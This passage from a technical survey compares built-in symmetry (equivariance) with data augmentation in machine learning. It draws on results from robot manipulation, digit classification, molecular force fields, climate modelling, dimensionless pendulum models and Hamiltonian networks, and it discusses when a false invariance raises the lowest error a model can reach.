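Control worsened much less than prediction did. Wang ran 48 pushing tasks in familiar and unfamiliar orientations with a planner that shares the symmetry. The ordinary model's final angle error was on average 3.7 degrees (18%) larger in the unfamiliar orientations (95% interval 1.5 to 6.0 degrees), while the one-step prediction error of a model of the same size had grown 16-fold. Frequent replanning probably corrects many of the prediction errors. The equivariant model's angle error did not change.

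One test used 40 recordings of real robot arms from the DROID collection, containing 1,240 single steps, almost all with the gripper pointing down. In that orientation, the equivariant and ordinary models were about equally accurate, with errors of 0.003 and 0.004. Under random rotations, the ordinary model's error grew 11.4-fold, while the equivariant model's stayed the same. However, Wang rotated the recorded data on a computer instead of moving a robot in new orientations. The test also used logged positions instead of camera images, so it left out most of what makes real robots hard to control.

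### Larger robot models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs a robot's movements. Most of the model is usually a large pretrained network that is not equivariant and is too expensive to rebuild. *SAVLA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves this part of the existing model GR00T N1.5 unchanged and adds the symmetry around it.

A small network estimates how far the scene has turned about the vertical axis. It gives a probability to each of eight angles, 45 degrees apart, and averages their directions using those probabilities as weights, so equal probabilities for 0 and 45 degrees give an estimate of 22.5 degrees. The system uses the estimate to warp the camera image back to the standard view, and the pretrained network then processes the warped image. A separate, exactly equivariant network combines the resulting features with reference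 points on the table, rotated by the same estimated angle, and produces the movements.

Li and colleagues tested both models under rotation on LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The original model succeeded in 41.5% of attempts on average, and the symmetry-aware version in 90.4%. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, which are in-distribution, the symmetry-aware version was 5.1 points better than the original.

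This is the largest of these tests, but its result does not come from built-in equivariance alone. The network that estimates the angle learned from synthetically rotated images, and the accuracy of its estimates limits how equivariant the whole system is. The warp is exact only for points on the tabletop, so it makes tall objects look distorted.

*EquiVLA* (2026) adds a symmetry to the same base model by averaging image features over eight rotations. The success rate rose from 78.1% to 92.6% on LIBERO and from 54% to 72% on five real-robot tasks. These results show better overall performance, but the tests did not isolate generalisation to new rotations. The equivariance is again approximate, because the pretrained network divides each image into square patches and a 45-degree rotation does not map the patches exactly onto one another.

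Augmenting a robot's training data is harder than augmenting images for classification, because the movement has to change with the image. Rotating a camera image does not directly determine how to rotate the corresponding movement in three dimensions. *Pix2Act* (2026) solves this by projecting movements into image coordinates, where the same transformation applies to the image and the movement. This augmentation encourages equivariance without an equivariant architecture.

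### Does an invariance learned through augmentation hold on new data?

In most of the comparisons above, augmentation did nearly as well as built-in symmetry. But apart from the transformation, the test objects and scenes still resembled those in training. An augmented network might be invariant only for inputs that resemble its training data in this way.

*On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia et al., 2023) compared three small networks trained on 10,000 transformed images of handwritten digits, leaving out the nines because they look like rotated sixes. The first network shared weights so as to be exactly invariant, the second relied on augmentation alone, and the third added a penalty on the difference between its outputs for x and gx. Training and test images had the same transformations, so the accuracies below are in-distribution. The equivariance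 error is half the squared distance between the raw outputs for x and gx.

| | Accuracy, quarter turns | Equivariance error, quarter turns | Accuracy, sideways shifts | Equivariance error, sideways shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight sharing | 94.6% | 0 | 96.6% | 0 |
| Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 96.2% | 50.8 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 93.1% | 0.01 |

The augmented network is almost as accurate as the exactly invariant one, but its raw outputs change a lot when a digit is rotated. Its accuracy can stay high because a classifier only has to score the right class above the others. Moskalev and colleagues found that the network places different orientations of the same digit far apart in its last hidden layer, though still inside the region for that digit. It also relies on different parts of the digit in different orientations. It appears to have learned separate classifiers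 for upright, sideways and upside-down digits instead of one invariant rule.

They then blended the test digits gradually into pictures of clothing and measured how much a transformation changed the networks' output probabilities. This change grew rapidly for the augmented network, even after a slight alteration to the images, but stayed low for the networks with weight sharing or the penalty. Weight sharing also preserved more of the original accuracy than augmentation did, while the penalty did so for shifts but not for rotations.

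The penalty therefore gave a more durable invariance but lowered accuracy by 6.1 points for rotations and 3.1 for shifts. Moskalev and colleagues attribute this drop to how the penalty changes the weights. For example, for a linear model w1x1 + w2x2, an input x = (1, 0) and its swapped version (0, 1), the penalty is (w1 − w2)²/2. If the weights start at (3, 1), gradient descent on the penalty alone moves them to (2, 2), which shortens the weight vector from 3.16 to 2.83. They prove that, in a linear network, this process never increases the largest factor by which the weights can amplify an input.

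The proof does not fully explain the loss of accuracy. In the example, the response to (1, 1) is 4 both before and after, so the model loses only its sensitivity to the swap. But all three tested versions of the penalty made the trained nonlinear networks much less sensitive to small changes of any kind and lowered their accuracy.

The result on clothing is harder to interpret because a network that hardly reacts to its input has a low equivariance error on any data, whether or not it has learned the invariance. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) reports an extreme case. The output probabilities of convolutional networks with random weights were far more invariant to rotation than those of trained networks, including equivariant ones, because the random networks' outputs barely changed from one input to another.

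To correct for this, Kvinge and colleagues also measured how far a network's hidden features move when an image turns, divided by the average distance between the features of different images. Making all features ten times smaller doesn't change this ratio. On several datasets unlike the training data, networks trained on rotated digits were nearly as invariant by this measure as networks designed for 45-degree turns, and both were much more invariant than networks with random weights. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that learned invariance generalises "mildly" to new data, but still consider an equivariant design safer when invariance is critical.

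Differences between the two experiments could explain why one found a rapid failure and the other a mild success. Moskalev and colleagues used networks without convolutions and measured the drift by output probabilities, while Kvinge and colleagues' more favourable result is for scaled features in convolutional networks. When measured by output probabilities, their augmented networks were less invariant than the equivariant ones on new data as well. Both experiments used networks trained on small images of digits, so neither shows how far a large pretrained network's invariance extends.

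Learned invariance can also be uneven within one dataset. Changes in lighting and background affect pictures of every class similarly, so a network could in principle learn to ignore them from the common classes and apply this to the rare ones. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, found that networks were much less invariant on classes with few examples, even when training gave the classes equal weight. Training a separate network to produce the variations and using it to augment the rare classes worked better. When the transformation is known, as with rotation, the designer can augment every class directly.

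Some learned invariances carry over to a new task. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) describes experiments with synthetic images in which the transformations of the objects were fully controlled. Networks learned one task and then transferred to another with different objects. Transfer performance depended more on whether the first task had taught the invariances the second needed than on the number of training examples, the network's design, or how closely the two sets of classes were related.

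### Why augmentation can help beyond the invariance

In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) measured the value of augmentation as the number of additional real images an ordinary network would need to reach the same accuracy without augmentation. In an in-distribution test, applying varied random changes to 50,000 small photographs improved accuracy as much as adding about 100,000 photographs. On photographs with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, strong augmentation improved accuracy more than any number of extra clean photographs.

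They also compared augmentation by mirror images with three kinds of network that are exactly invariant to mirroring. On in-distribution test data, augmentation gave higher accuracy with small and medium training sets, and the invariant networks caught up as the training set grew. If augmentation worked only by teaching the invariance, the exactly invariant networks should have done at least as well at every training set size.

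In a further experiment, Geiping and colleagues used augmentations unrelated to the variation in the test. They took one photograph from each of ten classes and trained a network to recognise it at random angles. Adding mirror images and random crops improved accuracy at other angles, even though rotation can't produce them, and crops helped a great deal. The test angles came from the same range as the training angles, so this test was close to in-distribution. Crops were also especially useful for recognising rotated photographs of other objects from the same classes, which is a larger shift.

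Their explanation is that random augmentation adds noise to the training steps, which leads to weights that can change more before the training error rises much. Such weights often go with better generalisation. Augmentation would then have this effect as well as teaching the invariance. That makes many comparisons hard to interpret, including those above where the equivariant network was trained without augmentation. It also means that an equivariant network may still gain from augmentations outside its own group, such as crops for a network with built-in rotations.

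These results don't contradict the finding that learned invariance can fail on unfamiliar inputs, because Geiping and colleagues measured accuracy, whereas Moskalev and colleagues' most negative result concerns how much the outputs change when inputs are transformed.

### Why ordinary convolutional networks are not fully shift-invariant

Convolution builds in the best-known symmetry, translation, but most convolutional networks have this symmetry only partly. In *Why Do Deep Convolutional Networks Generalize So Poorly to Small Image Transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed that the classifications of widely used image networks can change when an object moves by a few pixels. They traced this to layers that lower the resolution by keeping only some of the pixels.

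A row of eight pixels has the values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and wraps round at the end. Keeping the first, third, fifth and seventh pixels gives 1, 1, 1, 1. If the row shifts by one pixel, the same positions give 0, 0, 0, 0. A network that then adds up the values gets 4 before the shift and 0 after it. This effect is called aliasing. Once pixels are dropped, a fine pattern looks like a coarse one, here an evenly bright or evenly dark row. By the sampling theorem, every second pixel is enough to represent only patterns that take more than four pixels to repeat, and this one repeats every two.

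The effect accumulates over layers. A network that halves the resolution five times keeps one position in 32 along each axis. Its design guarantees the same result only if the image moves by a multiple of 32 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of one in 1,024 whole-pixel shifts. For the others, the network has to learn the invariance from data. Azulay and Weiss argue that it is unlikely to do so from common image collections, which are symmetry-biased in the terms used here because photographers tend to place and frame objects in similar ways.

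One repair is to blur the image, or the hidden features, just before discarding pixels. If we replace each value in the row with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour, every value becomes 0.5, and it doesn't matter which ones we keep. But later layers can then no longer distinguish the stripes from an even grey. The repair is also approximate, because practical blurs don't completely remove fine patterns, and a later ReLU can create new ones by cutting off a smooth wave at zero, which leaves sharp corners.

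Another fix is for the layer to choose which pixels to keep based on the input. It compares the odd-numbered positions with the even-numbered ones and keeps the set with the larger sum of squares. In the example, this is always the set of ones, wherever the row starts. The method is exact for whole-pixel shifts of an image that wraps round, unless the two sums are equal. It is a form of canonicalisation and has the same weakness, since a tiny change in the input can switch which set is kept and replace all the values at once.

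A designer can also avoid downsampling, but each skipped halving of the width and height makes the later layers process four times as many positions. Even then, the invariance is not exact for real photographs, because they have borders.

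## Does an invariance help when the shift is not one of its transformations?

Rotation cannot turn a cool molecule into a hot one, or a cold climate into a warm one, so the equal-error theorem does not limit a model's error under such shifts. An invariance can still help, for at least three reasons.

An invariance may still help when the shift is not one of its transformations, because it leaves fewer functions for training to choose from. This benefit depends on the model's other biases, as the point (1, 1) in the two-feature example showed.

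A new input can also consist of familiar parts. Suppose two distant bonds in a molecule can each be flat or twisted. In the training data, the energy is 0 when both are flat, 3 when only the first is twisted and 5 when only the second is. A model that adds up contributions from small neighbourhoods predicts 8 when both are twisted, a shape that is not in the training data. Rotation invariance contributes to this prediction even though a twist does not rotate the molecule as a whole, because the twist still rotates many of its parts. Twisting a bond turns one end of the molecule relative to the other. For an atom whose whole neighbourhood lies in that end, the twist is a pure rotation, which leaves the atom's contribution unchanged.

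Finally, an invariance can suggest a way to rewrite the inputs so that new values fall within the range seen in training. The clearest experiments on this come from climate science and mechanics.

### A molecule at higher temperatures

A common test for interatomic potentials uses a drug-like molecule, 3-(benzyloxy)pyridin-2-amine (3BPA). According to *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2022), its shape depends largely on how far it is twisted around three bonds, and it twists through a wider range of angles at higher temperatures. Researchers usually train the potential on 500 shapes from a simulation at 300 K, about room temperature, so tests at 300 K are in-distribution and tests at 600 K or 1200 K are out-of-distribution. *Node-Equivariant Message Passing for Efficient and Accurate Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports that the energies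 span 1.1 eV in training and about 4.5 eV in the hotter tests.

The table gives root-mean-square force errors in meV/Å. The figures for NequIP and MACE, two networks with vector and tensor features, come from *Topological Neural Networks go Persistent, Equivariant, and Continuous* (2024). Those for the earlier models come from *GPU-Accelerated Approximate Kernel Method for Quantum Machine Learning* (2022).

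| Model | Design | 300 K | 600 K | 1200 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sGDML | Kernel method on the whole molecule | 46.2 | 439.2 | 711.1 |
| GAP | Kernel method on atomic neighbourhoods | 87.3 | 151.9 | 305.5 |
| Linear ACE | Polynomials of atomic neighbourhoods | 27.1 | 64.3 | 187.0 |
| ANI | Network on atomic neighbourhoods, with much extra training data | 42.8 | 71.7 | 129.6 |
| NequIP | Network with vectors and tensors | 10.8 | 26.4 | 76.2 |
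| MACE | Network with vectors and tensors | 8.8 | 21.8 | 62.0 |

All six models predict the same energy when the molecule rotates, so these results do not show what happens without built-in symmetry. They compare different ways of using the same invariance, and the models also differ in size, form and training.

Linear ACE has about 2.5 times the error of NequIP at both 300 K and 1200 K, and about three times the error of MACE at every temperature. All three models' errors grow about sevenfold from 300 K to 1200 K, so the newer networks, NequIP and MACE, are better by the same factor on hot molecules as on cool ones. Under a transformation shift, by contrast, an equivariant network's advantage over an unconstrained one can become much larger.

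The two kernel methods give some support to the explanation based on familiar parts. At 300 K sGDML has about half the error of GAP, but at 1200 K it has more than twice GAP's error. Both are exactly invariant, but sGDML compares whole molecules, while GAP adds up contributions from each atom's neighbourhood. Familiar parts cannot fully explain the results for NequIP and MACE, because their layers pass information between neighbours, so each atom's contribution can depend on a larger region. Hot molecules also contain unfamiliar parts, because some of their bonds are stretched further than any in training.

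Broader training data also help. ANI was pretrained on 8.9 million structures and then fine-tuned on the 3BPA data at 300 K. It is less accurate than linear ACE at 300 K but more accurate at 1200 K.

The models compared in *Orchestr.AI* (2026) include SchNet, which has only scalar (invariant) features, and PaiNN, which adds vector (equivariant) ones. PaiNN's energy error was lower than SchNet's at 600 K (35 vs 55 meV) but higher at 1200 K (237 vs 191 meV). Its force error was lower at both temperatures, by 37% at 600 K and 5% at 1200 K. Equivariant features therefore do not guarantee better extrapolation than invariant ones.

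Differences in training can matter as much as differences in design. *MACE* (2022) reports that MACE outperformed NequIP and a related network, Allegro, by about 30% at 1200 K. In *Orchestr.AI*, NequIP did better than MACE, with a force error of 84 meV/Å compared with 101. That error for MACE is over 60% higher than the 62 in the table above. *Generalizing Abell-Tersoff bond-order potential with explicit high-order many-body correlations for robust extrapolation* (2026) notes that regularisation and how the data are normalised can greatly improve results on this test. It also describes a potential based on a physical formula for how a bond's surroundings affect its strength. This potential is about as accurate as linear ACE at 300 K and more accurate at 1200 K, so useful biases for this shift are not limited to symmetries.

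### Unfamiliar chemistry

Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *BOOM*, tested 15 models on ten properties of small molecules. They held out the molecules with the rarest values of each property, usually the very high and very low ones, and trained the models on part of the rest. The shift is therefore in the property values, although molecules with unusual values often have unusual structures too. Even the best model's average error was three times as large on the held-out molecules as on in-distribution ones. Many models distinguished extreme molecules from the rest but predicted values for them near the edge of the training range.

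GotenNet, an equivariant network, had the lowest out-of-distribution error on seven of the ten properties, and MACE had the lowest on two. Models that use three-dimensional structure generally did better than Transformers that read a molecule as a line of text. Their advantage could come from rotational symmetry or from the positions of the atoms, which the text does not contain. The study cannot separate these explanations, because every model that received atomic positions also had rotational symmetry built in.

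Three small graph networks in the study are easier to compare, with 200,000 to 217,000 weights each. The first uses only atoms and bonds, the second adds the distances between all pairs of atoms, and the third also updates the atoms' positions equivariantly in each layer. The table gives some of their out-of-distribution errors, each in the units of the predicted property.

| Property | Atoms and bonds | With distances | With equivariant positions |
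|---|---|---|---|
| Heat of formation | 29.2 | 23.4 | 19.2 |
| Density | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Polarisability | 2.79 | 5.61 | 5.66 |
| Heat capacity | 0.63 | 2.21 | 2.08 |

The equivariant network beat the network without distances on five of the ten properties and lost on the other five. It predicted heat capacity more accurately in distribution (an error of 0.27, compared with 0.38), but its out-of-distribution error was more than three times that of the network without distances. One possible reason is that heat capacity and the number of bonds both grow roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, while the number of pairs of atoms grows with its square. If that is the reason, a sum over familiar local parts extrapolates better here than a richer description of the whole molecule.

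ModernBERT, a text-based Transformer with 111 million weights and no built-in molecular symmetry, is also an exception. It beat the small equivariant network on four properties, including heat capacity (0.61). No model did well on the four properties that depend most directly on the arrangement of electrons, such as the dipole moment. Antoniuk and colleagues suspect that the inputs lack the necessary information about electrons, which rotational symmetry cannot supply.

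Large potentials have similar difficulties. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, examined four of them, the largest with 240 million weights and over 100 million training structures. All four have rotational symmetry built in, but their force errors were 2 to 10 times larger on structures with unusual forces, sizes or patterns of connection between atoms. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan did not compare these models with similar ones lacking the symmetry, so the results show only that the symmetry is not enough to prevent large errors.

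One of Kreiman and Krishnapriyan's remedies makes the input for a new molecule more like the training data. These potentials connect atoms that are closer than a cut-off distance, and an unusual molecule can produce an unusual network of connections. For each new molecule, they try ten cut-offs and keep the one whose connections most resemble those in training. Across 10,000 new molecules, this lowered the average force error of one potential, MACE-OFF, only from 26.75 to 26.0 meV/Å, and most of the gain came from a small share of the molecules.

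Their other remedy adjusts the network at test time. The network is first trained to reproduce both the accurate quantum-mechanical potential and an approximate one that takes little compute, using shared hidden features. For each new molecule, a few training steps on the approximate potential then adapt these features. On the same 10,000 molecules, this reduced another network's error from 22.9 to 19.9 meV/Å. In a harder test, a network trained on aspirin, benzene and uracil was used to simulate toluene and naphthalene. The simulations were stable with the adjustment but unstable without it, even with time steps 5,000 times shorter. The approximate potential in this test did need some accurate data for each new molecule, although 15 examples were enough for naphthalene.

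### A warmer climate

Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes about 100 km wide, which are too large to show individual clouds. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) trained networks to supply the missing effects by predicting how clouds and other small-scale processes heat and moisten a column of air. The inputs are the humidity and temperature at each height in the column and a few values at the surface.

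One input is specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in each kilogram of air. Its upper limit, reached at saturation, rises by roughly 7% per degree of warming, so a warmer climate produces values that a colder one never reaches. Beucler and colleagues replace specific humidity with relative humidity, which is specific humidity divided by its value at saturation.

Suppose saturated air at some height contains 10 grams of vapour per kilogram in a cold climate, and 17 grams in a climate 8 degrees warmer. Air at 80% relative humidity then contains 8 grams in the cold climate and 13.6 grams in the warm one. A network trained on the cold climate has no examples at that height with 13.6 grams, but it has many with a relative humidity of 80%, so the warm air is within its training range if its input is relative humidity instead of vapour content.

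This works only if clouds respond similarly to relative humidity in both climates, which is an approximate invariance suggested by physics. Beucler and colleagues rewrite two more inputs on the same principle. They replace temperature with the buoyancy of air rising from the surface, and adjust the heat carried by evaporation for how dry the air near the surface is.

The training data came from a simulated planet covered by ocean, with a surface 4 degrees colder than in a reference climate like today's. The test data came from the same planet with a surface 4 degrees warmer than the reference, and from a cold planet with continents. The table gives mean squared errors in W²/m⁴. The first column is in-distribution and the others are out-of-distribution.

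| Model | Same cold climate | 8 degrees warmer | Cold, with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, raw inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Linear, rewritten inputs | 295 | 671 | 245 |
| Network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, rewritten inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |

Here the two networks differ only in their inputs, so the comparison is fair. Their in-distribution errors are almost the same, but on the warmer planet, rewriting the inputs reduces the error by a factor of five. Much of the remaining increase, from 169 to 422, is because the warm climate is harder to predict. Even a network trained on it with raw inputs has an error of 362.

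Training on the warm planet and testing on the cold one gives further evidence that the range of the inputs matters. The network with raw inputs has an error of only 386, probably because the warm planet also has cool regions, so fewer of the test inputs are new. Rewriting the inputs reduces the error to 199.

Rewriting the inputs also seems to make the function itself simpler to learn. When Beucler and colleagues trained networks on both climates together, the one with rewritten inputs was still better in about 95% of cases, which the range cannot fully explain because neither climate was new. That network's predictions at each height depended mainly on conditions near that height, while the other network also relied on distant ones.

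The rewriting helps less with other kinds of shift. On the planet with continents, the rewritten network was less accurate than a plain linear model. Evaporation over land depends on more than the dryness of the air, so the third rewriting works less well there. When Beucler and colleagues trained on the planet with continents and tested on the one without, the rewriting raised the network's error from 247 to 312. Combining dropout with a layer that normalises the features reduced the error to 229. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

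All these results have two limitations. Beucler and colleagues chose the rewritings partly by how well they carried over from the cold climate to the reference one, so the choice did not rest on physics alone. They also tested only single predictions and did not feed them back into a running climate simulation, where errors could build up.

### Units and unseen sizes

Changing from metres to feet does not change how a pendulum swings. A formula in physics must therefore give matching answers in any consistent units, which makes it equivariant under a group of rescalings. *Dimensionless machine learning* (Villar, Yao and colleagues, 2022) builds this equivariance into a network by combining the inputs into unitless ratios. The network predicts a unitless number, and a final step multiplies it by a combination of the inputs that has the right units.

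Suppose we want to predict the period of a pendulum from its length L and the strength of gravity g, but all the training pendulums are between 0.5 and 2 metres long. The only combination of L and g with units of time is √(L/g), so the period of a small swing must be C√(L/g) for some constant C. A 1-metre pendulum on Earth has a period of 2.007 seconds, so C = 6.28. The formula then correctly predicts a period of 10.0 seconds for a 25-metre pendulum, whereas a straight line through the periods at 0.5 and 2 metres would predict 24.6 seconds.

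This case is a transformation shift, because in units of 25 metres and 5 seconds the long pendulum has length 1 and gravity still has the value 9.8, as for the 1-metre pendulum. Most problems are less simple. If the weight hangs from a spring, the mass m and the spring's stiffness k also matter, as does the ratio mg/(kL), the spring's stretch relative to its length. No change of units alters this ratio, so a pendulum with a new ratio is not a rescaled version of any training example.

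Villar and colleagues tested both situations on two such pendulums joined end to end. They trained two networks to predict the motion, one from ordinary quantities and the other from dimensionless ones. Both networks had the same size, training settings and number of inputs (32). In training, every mass, stiffness and length was between 1 and 2. The table gives relative errors.

| Test | Ordinary inputs | Dimensionless inputs |
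|---|---|---|
| Same ranges as in training | 0.0055 | 0.0061 |
| All quantities involving mass multiplied by 3 to 7 | 0.367 | 0.0089 |
| Masses, stiffnesses and lengths between 1 and 5 | 0.189 | 0.044 |

The first test is in-distribution, and the dimensionless network has no advantage there. The second is a transformation shift, which leaves the dimensionless inputs unchanged. In the third, which is the relevant test here, only one pendulum in 64 has its mass, stiffness and length all between 1 and 2. But gravity keeps its training range of 1 to 2, so mg/(kL) stays within its training limits of 0.25 and 4 for about four pendulums in five. For the rest, the ratio falls outside those limits, which may be why the dimensionless network's error still rises sevenfold, compared with 34-fold for the other network.

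Units also reduce the number of possible functions. In a separate experiment, Villar and colleagues looked for the formula for the energy of a single spring pendulum. Of the 187,500 candidate terms up to a certain complexity, only 286 have no units. With those 286, a linear fit found the exact formula from as few as 128 examples. When they added 500 randomly chosen terms with units, the fit no longer found it. This test was in-distribution, so it shows the benefit of having fewer functions separately from any effect of the input range.

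The method fails if an important quantity is missing. Villar and colleagues give the example of the light that a hot body emits. From the wavelength λ, the temperature T, the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k_B, the only combination with the right units is ck_BT/λ⁴, so the answer must be a constant times this. With the constant set to 2, this is the Rayleigh–Jeans law, which is accurate at long wavelengths. For a body at 300 K, it is within 0.5% of the true value at 4.8 millimetres but about 2,200 times too large at 4.8 micrometres. The correct formula also contains Planck's constant. A model trained without it, and only on long wavelengths, would fit its data almost perfectly and respect the units exactly, but still fail badly at short wavelengths.

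### Where the advantage of Hamiltonian networks comes from

Both of Villar and colleagues' pendulum networks were Hamiltonian neural networks. Such a network learns a single function H(q, p) of the positions q and momenta p, which plays the part of the energy, and computes the motion from its derivatives:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Along the predicted motion, H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0, so the network conserves its learned energy exactly, apart from numerical error. Energy is conserved when the laws of motion do not change with time, so its conservation is closely tied to an invariance. Hamiltonian networks usually predict simple mechanical systems better than neural ODEs, which learn the rates of change directly, and the common explanation was that Hamiltonian networks conserve energy.

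Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation on simulated pendulums in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. The shift was in how far ahead the networks had to predict, since the test predictions were 20 times as long as the training sequences. Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than neural ODEs that predicted the motion equally accurately.

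The true energy can change even when the network conserves its learned energy, because the two are different functions. Suppose the true energy is p²/2 + q²/2 and the network learns p²/2 + 1.1q²/2. Starting from q = 1 and p = 0, the learned energy stays at 0.55, so p²/2 must be 0.55 when q reaches 0. The true energy is then also 0.55, up from 0.5 at the start.

Gruver and colleagues penalised neural ODEs for departing from Hamiltonian motion. The penalty hardly improved long predictions, even when it made the departures very small. Most of the advantage of Hamiltonian networks came from a simpler assumption that many of them also contain, that position changes at a rate equal to velocity. A network with this assumption only has to learn the acceleration. For example, at a position of 3 and a velocity of 2, it sets the rate of change of position to 2, however unusual that state is. A plain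 neural ODE has to learn this relation from data and can get it wrong in new states.

Adding this assumption to neural ODEs closed most of the gap, and all of it for pendulums made of springs and described by ordinary coordinates. A gap remained for chains of rigid links described by angles, where the energy is easier to learn than the accelerations because its formula is much simpler. This advantage comes from how the network represents the function, and experiments with the penalty had already shown that Hamiltonian structure gives little benefit without that representation.

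Gruver and colleagues also trained the networks on simulated robots, whose energy changes through motors and contact with the ground. The Hamiltonian networks had trouble fitting even the training data and predicted worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot. Neural ODEs with the assumption about velocity but without built-in conservation of energy did best.

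## When does building in an invariance make a model worse?

Hamiltonian networks conserve energy, and they did worse than plain networks on simulated robots, whose motors add and remove energy. A built-in invariance that is false for the task also makes a model less accurate, and we can calculate the smallest error the model can reach. Even a true invariance can make a model less accurate, for example when the orientation of the training examples contains useful information.

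### The error floor of a false invariance

An invariant classifier gives one answer for a whole orbit. Suppose 60% of the inputs that occur on an orbit have label A and 40% have label B. The classifier does best by always answering A, so it is right at most 60% of the time, however much data it has. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, extend this to all orbits:

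error rate ≥ Σ (probability of the orbit) × (1 − share of its most common label),

where the sum is over orbits. A sufficiently flexible invariant network can reach this floor exactly.

An invariant model's minimum error rate on an orbit depends on how often each input in the orbit occurs. If a half turn changes the label but only 1% of the orbit's inputs are upside down, the minimum is 1%. It rises to 50% on test data where half of the orbit's inputs are upside down.

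For numerical answers, the lowest mean squared error an invariant model can reach on an orbit is the variance of the right answers there. If two equally common inputs in the same orbit have the answers 10 and 14, the best single prediction is 12, with a squared error of 4. For an equivariant network, we undo the transformations before taking the variance. In the earlier example of a steady wind, a northward throw landed 30 metres north and 2 metres east, and a southward throw landed 30 metres south and 2 metres east. Undoing the half turn moves the second landing point to 30 metres north and 2 metres west. The average of the two points is 30 metres due north, so if both throws are equally common, the best equivariant model predicts no sideways drift and misses both landing points by 2 metres.

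### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

A symmetry can hold for some inputs and not for others. Wang and colleagues classify each pair of an input x and a transformation g. The equivariance is correct if gx also occurs in the data with the transformed answer, incorrect if gx occurs with some other answer, and extrinsic if gx never occurs. Only incorrect pairs raise the lowest error an equivariant model can reach. For a half turn of a digit, a 0 is correct, a 6 is incorrect because it becomes a 9, and a 4 is extrinsic because an upside-down 4 is not a digit.

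One experiment compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that is invariant to quarter turns and reflections, using in-distribution tests on printed and handwritten digits. A half turn changes a printed six into a nine, so the invariant network must give both the same label. Because printed sixes and nines are about equally common, the network's accuracy is limited to about 50% on these two digits and 90% overall.

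| Accuracy (%) | All digits | 6 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, ordinary network | 96.6 | 94.9 | 96.1 | 97.1 | 92.9 |
| Printed, invariant network | 92.5 | 63.1 | 76.2 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Handwritten, ordinary network | 98.2 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Handwritten, invariant network | 96.2 | 93.7 | 95.3 | 91.8 | 95.0 |

The invariant network scored above 50% on printed sixes and nines, probably because in some fonts a 9 is not exactly an upside-down 6. A handwritten 9 differs more from an upside-down 6, so the network lost less accuracy on handwriting. Among handwritten digits, accuracy fell most for the 2, which can look like a 5 in a mirror, a confusion that a designer who considered only rotations would have missed.

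Building in a false mirror symmetry also limited a simulated robot that learned from demonstrations. One of its tasks, stacking a triangle on a cube, is the same when mirrored. The other, pushing a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, is not, so a mirror-equivariant network can choose the correct sides at most half the time. If a fraction c of the tasks are stacking, the network can succeed in at most 0.5 + 0.5c of them, or 75% for an even mixture. Its success rate was close to this limit for every mixture tested, while the ordinary network's rate hardly changed across mixtures.

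Extrinsic equivariance can help, but it can also make a task harder. Suppose the points (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) have label A, and (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, −1) have label B. The sign of the third coordinate separates the two labels. A linear classifier that is invariant to this sign can use only the first two coordinates, and no straight line separates (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (0, 1) and (1, 0). The error floor is zero because flipping the sign of a point's third coordinate never gives another point in the data, but the invariant linear classifier still gets at least one point wrong.

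Wang and colleagues found the same effect in a second sorting test. The left side of the robot's workspace had one of five shades of grey and the right side one of five others, so a mirrored scene never occurred. The equivariant network had to learn which shades belonged to which side, while the ordinary network could tell left from right directly. When tested in-distribution, the equivariant network succeeded in 71.5% of attempts and the ordinary one in 99.5%.

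### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Reflecting a chiral molecule reverses its handedness without changing its energy. If left-handed and right-handed forms are equally common, a reflection-invariant classifier cannot exceed 50% accuracy at telling them apart. In *Chi-Geometry* (2025), two networks with this invariance, DimeNet++ and the SE(3)-Transformer, did no better than chance.

The remedy is to use a smaller group. *Learning 3D Representations of Molecular Chirality with Invariance to Bond Rotations* (2021) reports accuracies above 98% for two networks that are invariant to rotations but not to reflections. But removing the constraint is not always enough. In *Chi-Geometry*, an ordinary graph network that received the atoms' positions and had no such invariance did not learn handedness, even in the simplest setting.

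The same limit applies to networks that generate molecules. A generator that assigns the same probability to a molecule and its mirror image must produce both equally often, whatever the training data contain. *E(3)-equivariant models cannot learn chirality* (2024) describes an attempt to make such a generator memorise 48 molecules, each with a definite handedness. The generator still produced each form with equal probability.

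### When a false symmetry is still better than none

The floor is only one part of a model's error, and a model without the symmetry may have larger errors for other reasons. Wang compared the two kinds of model under a transformation shift, in 25 combinations that varied the amount of training data and how strongly the true function was made to break the symmetry. The equivariant model had the lower error in at least 24 of them. When the symmetry was most strongly broken, the difference was 0.002 to 0.11, which is within the variation between runs. With an exact symmetry and 512 training examples, the equivariant model's error was 0.44 and the other model's was 2.25.

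Building in a badly chosen group can still be worse than building in none. In Adly's control, building in the wrong rotations greatly increased the data needed. If a symmetry holds only approximately, a designer can also relax it, as a later section explains.

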